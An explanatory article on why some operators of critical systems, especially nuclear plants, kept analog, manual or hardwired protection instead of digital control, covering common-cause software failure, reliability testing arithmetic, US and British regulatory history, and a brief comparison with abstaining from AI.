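# Deliberate refusal of digital control in critical systems, and whether operators could abstain from AI in the same way

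## What counts as deliberately refusing digital control

A critical system is one whose failure can kill many people or stop an essential service such as power, water or elections. Over the past fifty years, the operators of most such systems have moved towards digital control, meaning control by software that runs on computers or programmable controllers. Some operators kept relays in a reactor's shutdown system, crews who could switch a substation by hand, or a control network with no link to the outside, although digital or connected alternatives were on the market. Operators now face a similar decision about artificial intelligence, and these older cases are the nearest precedents. Some are weak ones, because old equipment often stays in service without anyone deciding to keep it.

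### Control, protection and the forms of refusal

Much of the engineering debate comes from nuclear power, where plants keep control and protection systems apart. A control system continuously adjusts feedwater, steam and turbine speed to hold the plant in its normal range. A protection system monitors the same plant and shuts it down when a reading passes a limit. *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), a National Research Council study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes protection equipment as physically separate from control equipment, with little or nothing in common with it. Protection equipment makes no fine adjustments, and once triggered it completes its action. Typically four parallel channels monitor the plant, and any two can trigger a shutdown. One broken channel can therefore neither block a shutdown nor cause one, and technicians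 can test a channel while the reactor runs.

An operator can accept computers for control but refuse them for protection, so refusal has to be judged separately for each function. Nearly all of the 109 American reactors operating at the time of the study had some digital components, and a few already had microprocessors in their protection systems.

Refusal takes three forms. The most familiar is hardwired (or analog) equipment, which works through fixed circuits, relays or mechanical parts and runs no software. It can do the whole job or back up a digital system, as at Hinkley Point C, the nuclear plant under construction in England. The second is manual operation, in which people at the equipment run it without the remote or automatic controls. The third is an air gap, which means that a control system has no connection to outside networks.

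Each form protects against a different danger. An operator with an air gap has refused only the connection to outside networks and may still use computers everywhere. The gap makes intrusion harder but doesn't protect against design errors already in the software. Hardwired equipment removes the risk of software error from the function it performs. Manual operation helps when remote or automatic controls are lost, but only if people have time to act. In a 1992 draft position, which the National Research Council study reproduces, the US regulator accepted manual action from the control room as a substitute for failed software if operators had enough time and information.

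### Choice, inertia and prohibition

Deliberate non-adoption is a decision, with stated reasons, not to use an available technology for a given function. From outside the plant, it looks the same as inertia, where old technology stays because a replacement would be costly or hard to license, and nobody has judged the old technology better.

American reactors in the 1990s show how hard it can be to distinguish deliberate refusal from inertia. Their analog systems had worked satisfactorily, but parts were ageing and vendors were dropping support. Digital electronics were expected to drift less, provide better displays and test themselves automatically, yet many utilities held back. A plant needed a licence amendment for any change that altered a technical specification in its licence or raised an "unreviewed safety question". Some utilities told a National Research Council committee that they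 budgeted six months to a year, and between half a million and several million dollars, for the regulatory review alone of a major digital upgrade. The regulator's staff disputed those figures, but the committee concluded that regulatory uncertainty and its associated cost were "a major contributor to the reluctance" of utilities to go digital. This reluctance was mostly inertia, since a utility that postponed an upgrade because of the expense of review was not judging analog systems to be safer.

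An operator that obeys a regulator's prohibition has not itself chosen to refuse digital control, even if the rule rests on careful reasoning, and may adopt digital control as soon as the rule changes. Some demanding rules stop short of prohibition. The 1992 draft position told applicants to treat software design errors as a credible cause of simultaneous failure. Where such a failure could disable a safety function, applicants had to provide a different means of protection. That means could be digital or not, so an applicant that used relays did so by choice.

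The test for every case is therefore who decided, for what stated reason, and at what cost. Who decided distinguishes an operator's choice from a regulator's. A stated reason distinguishes choice from inertia, but only if it dates from the time of the decision, because an operator stuck with old equipment can easily find reasons to prefer it afterwards. Cost indicates how much the reason mattered. Paying for a second system, or for staff to operate it, is stronger evidence of conviction than saving money by waiting.

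Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) that keeping software out of critical functions in nuclear command systems had helped to avert catastrophe. This is an expert's judgement of the result, and counting the case as deliberate refusal also requires evidence of who made the decision and why. The same evidence is needed for the long use of analog protection at American reactors before the conversion of the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania.

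### Why engineers treat software differently from relays

Relays wear out as their contacts corrode and their springs weaken, but different relays usually fail at different times, so a second and third copy give real protection. Software doesn't wear out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA pointed out that a program's faults are there from the first day and stay until somebody removes them. Its failures look random only because the inputs that expose the faults arrive unpredictably. If four channels run copies of the same program, they all contain the same fault and can fail together when they receive the same input. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent channels at once.

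The Turkey Point plant in Florida had a defect of this kind. Its owner had installed programmable controllers as load sequencers, the devices that bring safety equipment onto the emergency power supply in the right order. To raise reliability, the new sequencers also tested themselves automatically, which the owner presented as an improvement. On 3 November 1994 the sequencer at Unit 3 failed to respond to a safety signal from Unit 4. According to the National Research Council committee, the sequencers blocked equipment from starting during a self-test, and a real signal that arrived fifteen seconds or more into certain tests cancelled the test but left the block in place. The defect could have stopped any or all of the four sequencers, and the contractor's verification had missed it.

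The usual remedy is diversity, which means using two different technologies for the same safety function so that one kind of fault cannot defeat both. Diversity between two programs is less effective than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write separate versions of one program and ran the versions on a million inputs. They rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently at the 99% confidence level. Eight of the 27 had trouble with the case of three points on a straight line, although their algorithms and mistakes differed. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers tend to make mistakes on the same ones. The National Research Council committee concluded that using different programming teams, languages or vendors does not establish independence when the programs perform the same function. It had more confidence in functional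 diversity, where the components do different jobs. For instance, one component might trip the reactor based on the ratio of power to coolant flow, and another based on coolant temperature.

The committee also considered arrangements in which only one of the diverse components is digital, such as a computer alongside a relay system and a manual switch. It saw "no additional issues" in these arrangements beyond those that engineers already handled, which is the simplest technical argument for a hardwired or human backup.

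Relays can share a design error too, and redundant analog channels in nuclear plants generally use identical parts. The industry knowingly accepted this because it judged that mixing designs would add complexity and that analog equipment fails in more predictable and obvious ways. Analog equipment is more predictable partly because its behaviour is continuous, so if a circuit works properly at two nearby readings, an engineer can usually infer how it behaves between them. A program may treat one value or sequence quite differently from its neighbours, and testers can sample only a small fraction of the possibilities.

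How much of this advantage comes from hardware itself is debatable. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) responded to the advice to "build it in hardware instead" by observing that a complex function is hard to validate in either hardware or software. They conceded that building purely in hardware can push designers to keep a system simple, though it will then have fewer functions. On that argument, the benefit of a relay system comes largely from its limited functionality.

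### The arithmetic of testing

Engineers rate a protection system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act when needed. Call that probability *p*. If successive demands are independent, a system passes *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the true figure is no worse than *p*, a tester needs enough clean results that a system exactly that bad would pass them all only 5% of the time:

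*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a *p* of 1 in 10,000, this gives 29,956, or about 30,000, test demands without a failure. If a test fails, the engineers correct the software and start counting again. A smaller *p* requires proportionally more tests. At one simulated demand a minute, 30,000 tests would take three weeks, but the roughly three million needed for a *p* of 1 in a million would take nearly six years.

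Adding a second channel gets round this only to the extent that the two channels fail independently. Suppose that each channel fails once in 10,000 demands and that either can shut the plant down alone. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million demands (0.0001 × 0.0001). If 1% of each channel's failures come from a shared cause, that cause alone makes both fail together once in a million demands (0.01 × 0.0001), about a hundred times as often.

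A tester also can't easily show that the overlap is small. Butler and Finelli imagined programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, any two of the programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a thousand times higher, a hundred years of testing would still probably reveal no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

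Butler and Finelli's best-known calculation concerns aircraft. If a system may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, its mean time to failure must be about ten billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take over 1.1 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing ten thousand. These figures do not carry over directly to a reactor's protection system. As they noted, testing becomes feasible when a system receives inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than real time. Emergency demands are rare, and testers can simulate them one after another, so running 30,000 tests is practical.

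Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior knowledge of a program should believe after watching it run without failure. If it has run for a thousand hours, for example, the observer should give it an even chance of running another thousand without failure. Stronger claims need other evidence, such as the record of similar products or the quality of the development process, but they found this evidence too weak to establish very high reliability. One solution was to avoid depending on software to be that reliable. They cited British nuclear guidelines that never allowed a safety case to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

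Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied ever having set a numerical limit, though readers have sometimes treated one as a law of nature. They called a single limit for all systems absurd. They wrote that cheaper computing had made very large simulated test campaigns feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the simulator, and the method of marking each response right or wrong, could be trusted. They still held that some systems have requirements beyond what engineers can demonstrate before operation.

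The National Research Council committee was more permissive, holding that assigning failure probabilities to software is not substantially different from handling other rare events, and that random testing combined with expert judgement can yield bounded estimates. Leveson, a member of the committee, disagreed, but the footnote recording her dissent gives no reasons. Practice at the time was unsettled. According to the committee's study, General Electric left software failure out of the risk assessment for its new reactor design because it assumed that quality assurance had dealt with it. The assessment for Westinghouse's AP600 used a common-mode failure figure of 1.1 in 100,000 demands for an individual software module. By the formula above, confirming that figure through testing would take about 270,000 demands without a failure.

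*Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) still describes the reliability of these systems as hard to quantify, because operating experience is limited and analysts do not classify failures consistently. This gives an operator a reason to doubt a very low failure figure for software, but it does not prove that analog protection fails less often. The 1997 committee had most of the same evidence and found "no insurmountable barriers" to digital systems in nuclear plants.

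### AI abstention

AI abstention is a decision not to let available machine-learned models perform or directly influence a stated function. As with relays, the decision applies to a particular function, so a utility that uses a language model to draft maintenance reports can still abstain from AI in reactor shutdown. But if operators routinely accept the settings a model recommends, the model directly influences control, even if a person enters them. The same test of who decided, why, and what they gave up applies here.

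Learned models make the testing problem harder. Advisers to the US regulator listed neural networks among worrying developments as early as 1992. For a conventional shutdown program, engineers can specify what it must do at each combination of readings, inspect the code against that specification and, if the program is small enough, prove that the two agree. A learned model gets its behaviour from training data, often without a complete specification, so testing has to supply more of the evidence. The tests must also resemble real demands, which is hard when the input is an image, a page of text or thousands of sensor readings, and when the dangerous cases may be the ones missing from the data. Retraining produces a different program, so earlier successful tests are only partial evidence that it is safe. A second model is also a doubtful backup, because two suppliers may have trained on much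 the same data or adapted the same underlying model, and even a 1% overlap in their failures would remove most of the benefit of having two.

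## US nuclear plants: analog protection systems until 2026

In January 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed the owner of the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania to replace the analog protection systems of its two reactors with a digital system. Much of the country's operating fleet still relied on analog controls, according to the NRC (2026). France, Germany, Japan and South Korea had all-digital protection systems in operation by about 2010, Nuclear Engineering International reported. American utilities had long used computers in other parts of their plants, so they had evidently not rejected digital technology as a whole.

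### How an analog protection system works

The chain begins with sensors that measure coolant pressure, temperature and flow, and the density of neutrons in the core. Each sensor produces an electrical signal that rises and falls with the quantity it measures. A circuit called a bistable switches its output when this signal crosses a fixed limit. Each of the four channels has its own bistables and power supply.

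Relays then combine the channels' outputs. Their contacts form a circuit that stays closed if only one channel signals a trip (an automatic shutdown) and opens if two or more do. The open circuit releases the reactor trip breakers, which cut the current to the control-rod drives. In a pressurised-water reactor, that current powers magnetic grips that hold the rods above the core, and without it the rods fall in under their own weight. Limerick has boiling-water reactors, whose rods enter from below. There, the loss of power opens valves that let high-pressure water push the rods up into the core. Operators can also shut down the reactor by hand from the control room.

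With this arrangement, a broken wire or a dead power supply tends to shut the reactor down. Emergency cooling can't work that way, because its pumps need electricity. At Oconee, a three-reactor plant in South Carolina, a loss of power to the protection equipment shuts down the reactor but does not start the emergency cooling.

In mostly analog equipment between 1984 and 1995, bistables failed about once in 1,800 demands and relays about once in 40,000, according to NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026), which Idaho National Laboratory prepared. Since any two channels can trip the reactor, three of the four bistables would have to fail together to block a shutdown. If they failed independently, that would happen less than once in a billion demands. A mistake that affects all four, such as calibrating every channel against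 the same wrong reference, is far more likely.

### Early trip computers and the 1993 policy

Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2 was the first American plant to use digital computers in its trip logic, according to the NRC. From the late 1970s, its computers calculated two of the quantities that could trigger a trip: how close the coolant was to boiling in a way that would leave the fuel poorly cooled, and the peak power at any point in the core. No instrument measures either directly, so a program had to calculate them from rod positions, neutron readings, and the coolant's temperature, flow and pressure. Six more Combustion Engineering reactors later used these "core protection calculators".

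US plants had digital protection systems in service well before the NRC had a settled policy on shared software failure. *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure* (Benner and Arndt, 2021) explains that reviewers had attributed common-cause failure to manufacturing or environmental problems and had generally left it out of design reviews. That approach did not suit digital systems, because it would miss a coding error shared by every channel.

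The Commission settled its position in 1993, and NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* lists four requirements. Applicants had to assess whether their design had enough diversity, and to analyse each credible shared failure against every accident in the plant's safety analysis. Where a shared failure could disable a safety function, they had to provide a different means of protection, as the 1992 draft had required, and document why the same fault was unlikely to disable it too. The main control room also needed displays and manual controls independent of the safety computers.

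The Commission had softened its staff's proposal. It allowed applicants to use realistic assumptions in the analysis, because it considered shared software failure less likely than the accidents a plant must be designed to withstand. The backup could be ordinary equipment of sufficient quality, without a full safety classification. The staff had wanted the manual controls to be hardwired, but the Commission reduced this to general guidance, to be applied case by case. The 1993 policy made digital protection more expensive but did not prohibit it.

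### Oconee's conversion

Duke Energy's three reactors at Oconee had analog protection equipment from the 1970s. During the 1990s, weak points in the plant's analog controls caused unplanned shutdowns. Starting in 1998, Duke replaced the controls for feedwater, turbines and rod drives with digital ones. The replaced controls were not safety systems, so Duke had more freedom to change them.

The protection system took much longer. In 2000 the NRC gave general approval to four digital platforms for safety use, among them Teleperm XS from the French company Areva, but each plant still needed its own licence amendment. Duke applied in 2006 but withdrew because Areva had not finished the plant-specific design and the NRC wanted final documents. Duke applied again in January 2008 and received approval in January 2010, after 142 document submissions, 16 supplements and four audits. It installed the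 new equipment during refuelling outages from 2011 to 2013.

H. M. Hashemian, an instrumentation engineer who described the review in Nuclear Engineering International, attributed the delay mainly to Duke and Areva, which had departed from long-standing guidance on software testing and had not given the NRC enough information to judge their alternatives. He also attributed part of it to the NRC, which had never reviewed a complete digital replacement, was issuing new guidance during the review, and had given Teleperm a general approval that was now outdated. He added that the agency had historically resisted fully digital protection systems.

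Nuclear Energy Insider's *US operator urges faster changes to I&C rules holding back digitization* cites the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, as saying that the review took five years. The successful application took two years, so the longer figure makes sense only if it includes the abandoned application and some of the preparation.

Oconee's new system kept the four channels, the two-of-four vote and the existing sensors. Areva argued that the digital system was functionally diverse because it was divided into independent subsystems that respond to the same event in different ways. The NRC accepted the design, which showed that a utility willing to complete the approval process could convert a whole protection system under the 1993 policy.

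### The looser policy of 2023

Few utilities followed Duke, and the NRC spent much of the next decade revising its procedures. From December 2018 it offered an alternate review, in which an applicant makes one submission and gets a decision earlier in the design process.

In May 2023 the Commission revised its policy on shared software failure. It approved, with changes, the staff's proposal in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), and *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Veil, 2023) gives the resulting text. An applicant may now show that other design measures adequately prevent or mitigate a shared failure, or that the failure would add too little risk to matter. The applicant must provide a diverse means only if the failure is significant for risk and the other measures fall short.

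Dorman wrote that there was still too little experience to estimate the probability of digital common-cause failure reliably. The staff would therefore accept calculations that assumed a pessimistic probability and showed that the plant could tolerate it. For the most important safety equipment, the staff would not accept a claim that good design had made the failure improbable.

The staff also wanted to keep the requirement for independent manual controls. Without them, operators facing a shared computer failure could not stop the nuclear reaction, cool the core, maintain the coolant supply or seal the containment. The Nuclear Energy Institute asked for this requirement to depend on risk as well, which the staff called impractical. The Commission gave the industry more than its staff had recommended. Its edits, in NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital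 I&C Systems*, limit the requirement to functions that matter for risk and let an applicant propose another approach with a comparable level of safety. As in 1993, the manual controls need not be hardwired.

### What is first about Limerick

Limerick's reactors entered service in 1986 and 1990, and their licences run to 2044 and 2049, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*. The owner, Constellation (2026), put the cost at $167 million and called the project "the first large-scale demonstration of a digital safety system upgrade" at an operating American plant. That claim is hard to reconcile with Oconee, where Duke had converted the protection systems of three reactors more than a decade earlier.

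The NRC made a narrower claim, calling Limerick the first operating plant authorised to make a major retrofit that "replaces multiple analog safety systems with a single digital plant protection system". Oconee had digitised its reactor trip and its emergency safeguards as two separate systems. At Limerick, one platform will trip the reactor, close the valves that isolate the containment and start emergency core cooling. Combining these functions reduces equipment and maintenance, but one software fault could affect more functions, so the backups become more important.

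*I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024), a presentation by a Constellation engineer, describes two diverse systems with overlapping capabilities. A Diverse Protection System will operate alongside the main protection system and run on the plant's general control platform, which also handles the turbine. That platform will also host the redundant reactivity control system, which shuts down the reactor if the normal trip fails. *Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Pilot Upgrade* (Hunton, England and colleagues, 2023) explains that federal rules require the redundant reactivity control system to be fully independent of the main protection system, although the two may share sensor transmitters.

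Both of these backups are digital. Limerick gets its diversity from a second computer platform and does not keep the old relay logic as a reserve. A fault in the general control platform could disable both backups at once, but the main protection system would still work. A badly calibrated transmitter could give wrong readings to both the main system and a backup.

The NRC's policy calls for control-room displays and manual switches that a failure of the protection computers is unlikely to disable, or for a comparably safe alternative. Schumacher's slides also list manual operation of standby liquid control, in which operators inject a neutron-absorbing solution into the reactor to stop the reaction.

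### What operating experience shows

The longest American record of digital protection comes from the core protection calculators. In *Risk implications of digital reactor protection system operating experience*, Bickel (2008) reviewed 1.27 million hours of operation at seven reactors between 1984 and 2006. Of 141 reported events, 26 involved some form of common-cause failure, mostly redundant sensors or channels that had drifted out of calibration, which also happens in analog systems. Six events were more serious because personnel errors had put incorrect data into every redundant computer. One of the six involved a latent error in a software update.

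Bickel, a nuclear engineering consultant, later extended the review to 1979–2008 in Nuclear Engineering International and still found only one latent software error. It was in an update meant to let the program switch to a backup sensor if the primary one failed. If the backup also failed, the program kept using the last good reading indefinitely. With several failed sensors, it could have missed a real emergency. Testing before release did not reveal the error. A reviewer found it after the software had run for more than 2,700 hours, during which no emergency had needed that part of the program.

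From this case, Bickel estimated that latent software error would defeat the trip function about 1.8 times in 100,000 demands. Calibration, hardware and data errors contributed more than thirty times as much to the chance of failure. The software estimate depends heavily on how quickly somebody finds the error. If this one had gone undetected for ten years, the same calculation would give about 6 failures in 10,000 demands, slightly worse than the limit of 5 in 10,000 that Bickel proposed for the whole logic system.

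Ten years is a realistic figure, and Bickel's examples come from relay logic. At Millstone 1 in Connecticut, analysts found a single time-delay relay whose failure could have stopped the plant from reconnecting its emergency power. They then found crossed wiring that would have sent emergency coolant to the broken pipe loop instead of the intact one. Both errors had gone unnoticed for about a decade. A design mistake can evidently stay hidden in hardwired logic as long as in software, at least when the logic is complicated.

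Bickel derived his limit from the whole shutdown chain:

*P*(shutdown fails) = (*P*(sensors) + *P*(logic) + *P*(breakers)) × *P*(operator) + *P*(rods)

The calculation includes the operator because someone in the control room may still trip the reactor when the automatic chain fails. Bickel put the sensors' chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, the breakers' at 1.4 in 100,000, the operator's at 1 in 100 and the rods' at 1.2 in a million. With logic that fails once in 2,000 demands, the chance that the reactor fails to trip is about 7 in a million. Logic fifty times better would reduce that only to about 2.4 in a million, and Bickel found that improvements beyond 1 in 2,000 made no measurable difference to the estimated frequency of core damage. This holds only if the manual route is separate from the automatic one. Without the operator, the chance of failure would be about 600 in a million, which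 is a good reason to keep the manual controls that the NRC's staff defended in 2022.

Wider surveys are consistent with Bickel's findings, though they can't establish the failure rate. The 2026 NRC report summarises a study of digital failures from 1987 to 2006 by the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body. The study found 27 events in safety systems in which redundant channels shared a defect, but none in which a shared failure disabled a whole system. The one potential case involving software was a flawed self-test like the one at Turkey Point.

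For 2016–2023, the report identified 43 digital failures, 23 in hardware and 20 in software, among 1,580 event reports from American plants. Many of the 43 occurred in turbine and feedwater controls, and only about 7% involved the reactor protection system itself. Digital failures caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor trips, or 5.6%. An earlier NRC review, covering five years from 1994, attributed about 9% of trips to digital failures, but the two reviews sorted events differently.

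These are counts of failures, without matching counts of how many digital systems were running or how often they had to act. The digital share of event reports rose from 1.4% in 2016 to 5.6% in 2023, as the number of digital reports rose from five to eight and the total number of all reports fell by more than half.

Some evidence favours hardwired equipment. The same report cites a Norwegian handbook for offshore oil platforms, whose estimates for an input, a logic unit and an output add up to 8 dangerous failures per million hours for a programmable safety system and 0.1 for a hardwired one. The handbook's figures for logic units rest largely on manufacturers' estimates and expert judgement, so the eightyfold gap is only rough. American digital protection systems have a good record, but nobody has shown that they fail less often than the relays they replace.

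### The cost of changing and the cost of waiting

The shortage of analog parts and vendor support that utilities faced in the 1990s did not ease. Hunton and colleagues wrote that the cost of keeping the older systems running was rising rapidly, and that old technology and labour-intensive operation had contributed to several plants closing early.

Idaho National Laboratory prepared a business case for digitising four safety-related systems at a two-reactor plant. Schumacher's presentation reproduces the results as illustrative figures. The capital cost would be $70–120 million, and the owner would save more than $4 million a year, including the work of 8 to 12 full-time staff, 4,000 to 6,000 hours of contract labour, and $1.5–2 million in materials. The payback period would be 12 to 15 years, with a return of 12–18%.

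The result depends on what the analog parts would otherwise have cost. At $4 million a year, even a $70 million project would take more than 17 years to pay for itself, so the shorter payback must include other savings, such as avoiding future price rises for parts. Limerick's budget of $167 million is well above the top of the range, although the project's scope grew after it began. Savings of about $4 million a year would not recover that sum before the licences expire.

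Licensing added a risk that was harder to budget for. John Connelly, an engineering manager at Exelon, which then owned Limerick, complained around 2016 that utilities got approval only after the factory acceptance test, when they had already spent much of the money. He called this a financial risk "that most licensees simply cannot tolerate". He also objected that the NRC's review guidance assumed a shared software failure would happen unless the utility could rule it out through internal diversity or a very simple design.

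### How much of the delay was deliberate

The industry blames the rules. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades* called them "outdated and unwieldy", but acknowledged that the United States had also built few new reactors since the 1970s. The utilities' conduct supports much of this account. For twenty years they had been digitising turbine and feedwater controls, which they could often change without a full licence review. Connelly credited such conversions with a 95% reduction in output lost to forced outages. An operator that avoided digital protection because it distrusted software would be unlikely to praise digital controls in this way.

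The industry's account is less convincing for the years after 2018. Hunton and colleagues, five of whom worked for Constellation, wrote in 2023 that the regulatory barriers had "been largely addressed", yet utilities remained reluctant because none wanted to be the first to take a reactor protection system through the new review. That reluctance was inertia, even if it made commercial sense. Limerick went ahead with support from the US Department of Energy.

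The evidence of a deliberate choice is stronger for the regulator. It gave its reasons when it made the decision in 1993, and the National Research Council's committee endorsed the basic position four years later. In 2022 the regulator's staff admitted that they still could not quantify shared software failure, which shows that the concern was more than bureaucratic habit. The surveys found no disabling shared failure, which is reassuring, but protection systems are rarely called on to act, and the testing arithmetic shows why a short record without failures proves little.

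The NRC, however, chose to require diversity, in the form of a second means of protection and independent manual controls. It never judged analog protection to be better, and NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Control* states that the agency expects greater use of digital technology to improve safety. The utilities gave cost and licensing as their reasons for keeping relays, and neither Duke nor Exelon claimed that relays were safer. The long analog period was therefore mostly due to the utilities' inertia, which the NRC's deliberate safety policy helped to prolong. That policy still applies to Limerick in a looser form.

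## British and Finnish reactors: a hardwired backup to digital protection

Limerick's backups run on a second computer platform. In 2009 British regulators examined a new reactor design that also relied on two computer platforms, each backing up the other, and doubted that they would fail independently. As a result, the reactors under construction at Hinkley Point C in Somerset will have an additional protection system that runs no software. Hinkley Point C had no old equipment to keep, so inertia can't explain this decision. The supplier developed the system specially for the plant, and the regulators gave their reasons at the time.

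### The precedent at Sizewell B

Sizewell B in Suffolk, completed in 1995, is still Britain's newest reactor. It has a computerised primary protection system and a secondary one made of laddics, magnetic logic elements that need no software. The *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment*, written by nuclear inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 2009, reports the claim that the computerised system alone would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. For the most frequent faults, the claim was that the two systems together would fail no more than once in 10 million.

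If the systems fail independently, the laddics must fail no more than once in 1,000 demands to meet the combined figure. That is a modest requirement, and about 3,000 failure-free test demands would support it with 95% confidence. Operators at Sizewell B can also trip the reactor themselves using hardwired controls.

### The EPR's two software platforms

The French utility EDF and the reactor builder AREVA submitted the EPR (European Pressurised Water Reactor) for Britain's Generic Design Assessment, in which regulators review a reactor design before a developer commits to a site. They copied its control systems from Flamanville 3, an EPR then under construction in Normandy. Teleperm XS, the platform Duke chose for Oconee, ran the main protection system. SPPA-T2000, from Siemens, ran everyday control, the operators' workstations and a second set of protective functions. The same company had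 originally developed both platforms.

On 16 April 2009 HSE's inspectors raised a formal regulatory issue and warned that it could prevent approval. They objected that less important systems could send commands to the main protection system, whereas British practice normally allowed data only to flow out of it. The control room had no displays or manual controls of the highest safety class, and an operator's command to trip the reactor appeared to pass through a computer system of the lowest safety class.

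The inspectors also disputed the reliability figures. EDF and AREVA claimed that the shared processing parts of Teleperm XS would fail once in 100,000 demands and those of SPPA-T2000 once in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives one failure in a billion demands, a hundred times better than the claim for Sizewell B. The Teleperm claim went beyond the usual limit for software of one failure in 10,000 demands, a limit that also appeared in guidance from the French regulator's own advisers. As far as HSE knew, Siemens had not developed SPPA-T2000 to the standards for nuclear protection systems.

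If just 1% of Teleperm's failures also disabled SPPA-T2000, the pair would fail about once in 10 million demands, a hundred times more often than the designers claimed. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) took over the work of HSE's nuclear inspectors in 2011. Its *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) reports that the designers' own analysis found some overlap, with hardware and software components common to Teleperm and a newer version of SPPA-T2000. EDF and AREVA agreed to replace firmware in one platform and a communications chip in the other, and to avoid certain shared modules.

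The designers could not simply lower their claims. They tried less demanding figures in a sensitivity study, and the plant's estimated risk rose to levels close to or above the limits in HSE's safety principles. They therefore needed another system. In response to the 2009 issue, they committed themselves to the following changes:

| System | Original claim (failures on demand) | Revised claim (failures on demand) |
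|---|---|---|
| Teleperm XS | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| SPPA-T2000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Non-computerised system | none planned | 1 in 1,000 |
| All systems, if independent | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The combined figure is the same, but each part of it is now much easier to support. Supporting the original claim for Teleperm by testing would have taken about 300,000 demands without a failure. ONR instead required 50,000 tests, 48,000 of them statistical. If all 48,000 succeed, they will support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 demands with more than 99% confidence. Independent failure is also more plausible for a program and a fixed circuit than for two programs.

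### Who chose the hardwired solution

HSE told EDF and AREVA to determine whether a hardware backup was reasonably practicable, but did not order them to install one. It pointed out that Sizewell B, Westinghouse's AP1000 and the Finnish EPR at Olkiluoto 3 all had such a backup. The designers then proposed their own version, and HSE closed the main issue in November 2010, although related work continued until the end of the assessment. The designers had some choice of solution, but much less freedom to leave the problem unsolved, because HSE could have withheld approval.

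EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), the pre-construction safety report for the design, explains that the new system is diverse so that it and the computers together are sufficiently reliable, and that diversity is not an end in itself. This stated purpose is narrower than a general preference for old technology.

According to ONR (2024), the British regulator's review of its own influence on the Hinkley Point C design, the British, Finnish and French regulators said in a joint public statement that they had all identified the problem and asked for improvements. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 already had a hardwired backup in its design at the time of the British assessment. The British regulator took this as a sign that adding one would not require disproportionate effort.

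At Flamanville 3 in France, which was further advanced, the designers instead duplicated some safety functions between the two existing software platforms. ONR describes this as a different way to achieve a similar outcome. Three regulators with the same objection therefore accepted two technical solutions, partly because the projects were at different stages. A hardwired backup was easier to add in Britain because construction had not started. The French solution weakens any claim that safety strictly required equipment without software, though it depends more heavily on the two related platforms being independent of each other.

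### What the non-computerised safety system does

If all the computerised controls fail, the system automatically trips the reactor and turbine and starts some of the emergency equipment. In its 2009 assessment, HSE envisaged that operators would not need to act for the first 30 minutes. They would then use conventional switches and indicators to bring the plant to a stable state and keep it there until the computers recovered.

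The equipment is divided into four sets in separate parts of the plant, and any two sets can trigger an automatic action. The sets exchange signals through dedicated wires. The circuits include both digital and analogue components but run no software, so "hardwired" describes them better than "analogue". A clock signal passes through the logic so that a failed component shows up during normal operation.

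Inside the system, a lost signal counts as a vote to act. The final outputs, unlike the American trip relays, need power to open the trip breakers or start equipment. This helps prevent false trips, which the design had to avoid, but a power failure inside the backup could stop it from acting. ONR told the future operator to assess that danger.

Computers in the backup only handle alarm messages and data logging, and a one-way link sends this information to the plant network. The backup receives one signal from the SPPA-T2000 platform, which indicates that the platform is still working. Operators use it to know when they can switch to the backup's controls. The backup and the computers both draw power from the electrical supplies in each part of the plant, but EDF and AREVA specified that a different organisation would design the backup's power modules and that these would contain no computers.

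The systems are less separate at the sensors. EDF and AREVA planned, based on preliminary calculations, for the backup to share sensors and signal-conditioning modules with one of the software systems, though not with the main protection system. ONR asked for detailed calculations to confirm this before the operator poured safety-related concrete for the reactor buildings. It had also found that, for many protective actions, all the safety systems depended on the same single measured quantity. The designers replied that most of these cases had no suitable alternative, but they agreed to use sensors that work on different principles where practicable, such as strain gauges alongside devices that detect movement magnetically, as at Sizewell B.

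Even diverse parts can fail together if engineers arrange them badly. To protect against common faults, the designers used two types of signal-conditioning module. In a few cases, they put one type in two channels and the other type in the remaining two. A shared fault could then disable two channels while a third was out for maintenance, leaving only one healthy channel when two votes were needed to act. The designers rearranged the modules in response to ONR's questions.

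### What testing has shown

The French company TechnicAtome is supplying the hardwired backup on a platform called UNICORN. ONR's *Hinkley Point C*, its report on a September 2024 inspection, describes UNICORN as the first of its kind and designed specifically for the plant. Hinkley Point C therefore cannot rely on the long service record that often makes old equipment attractive, and it needs new evidence for the backup as well as for its software.

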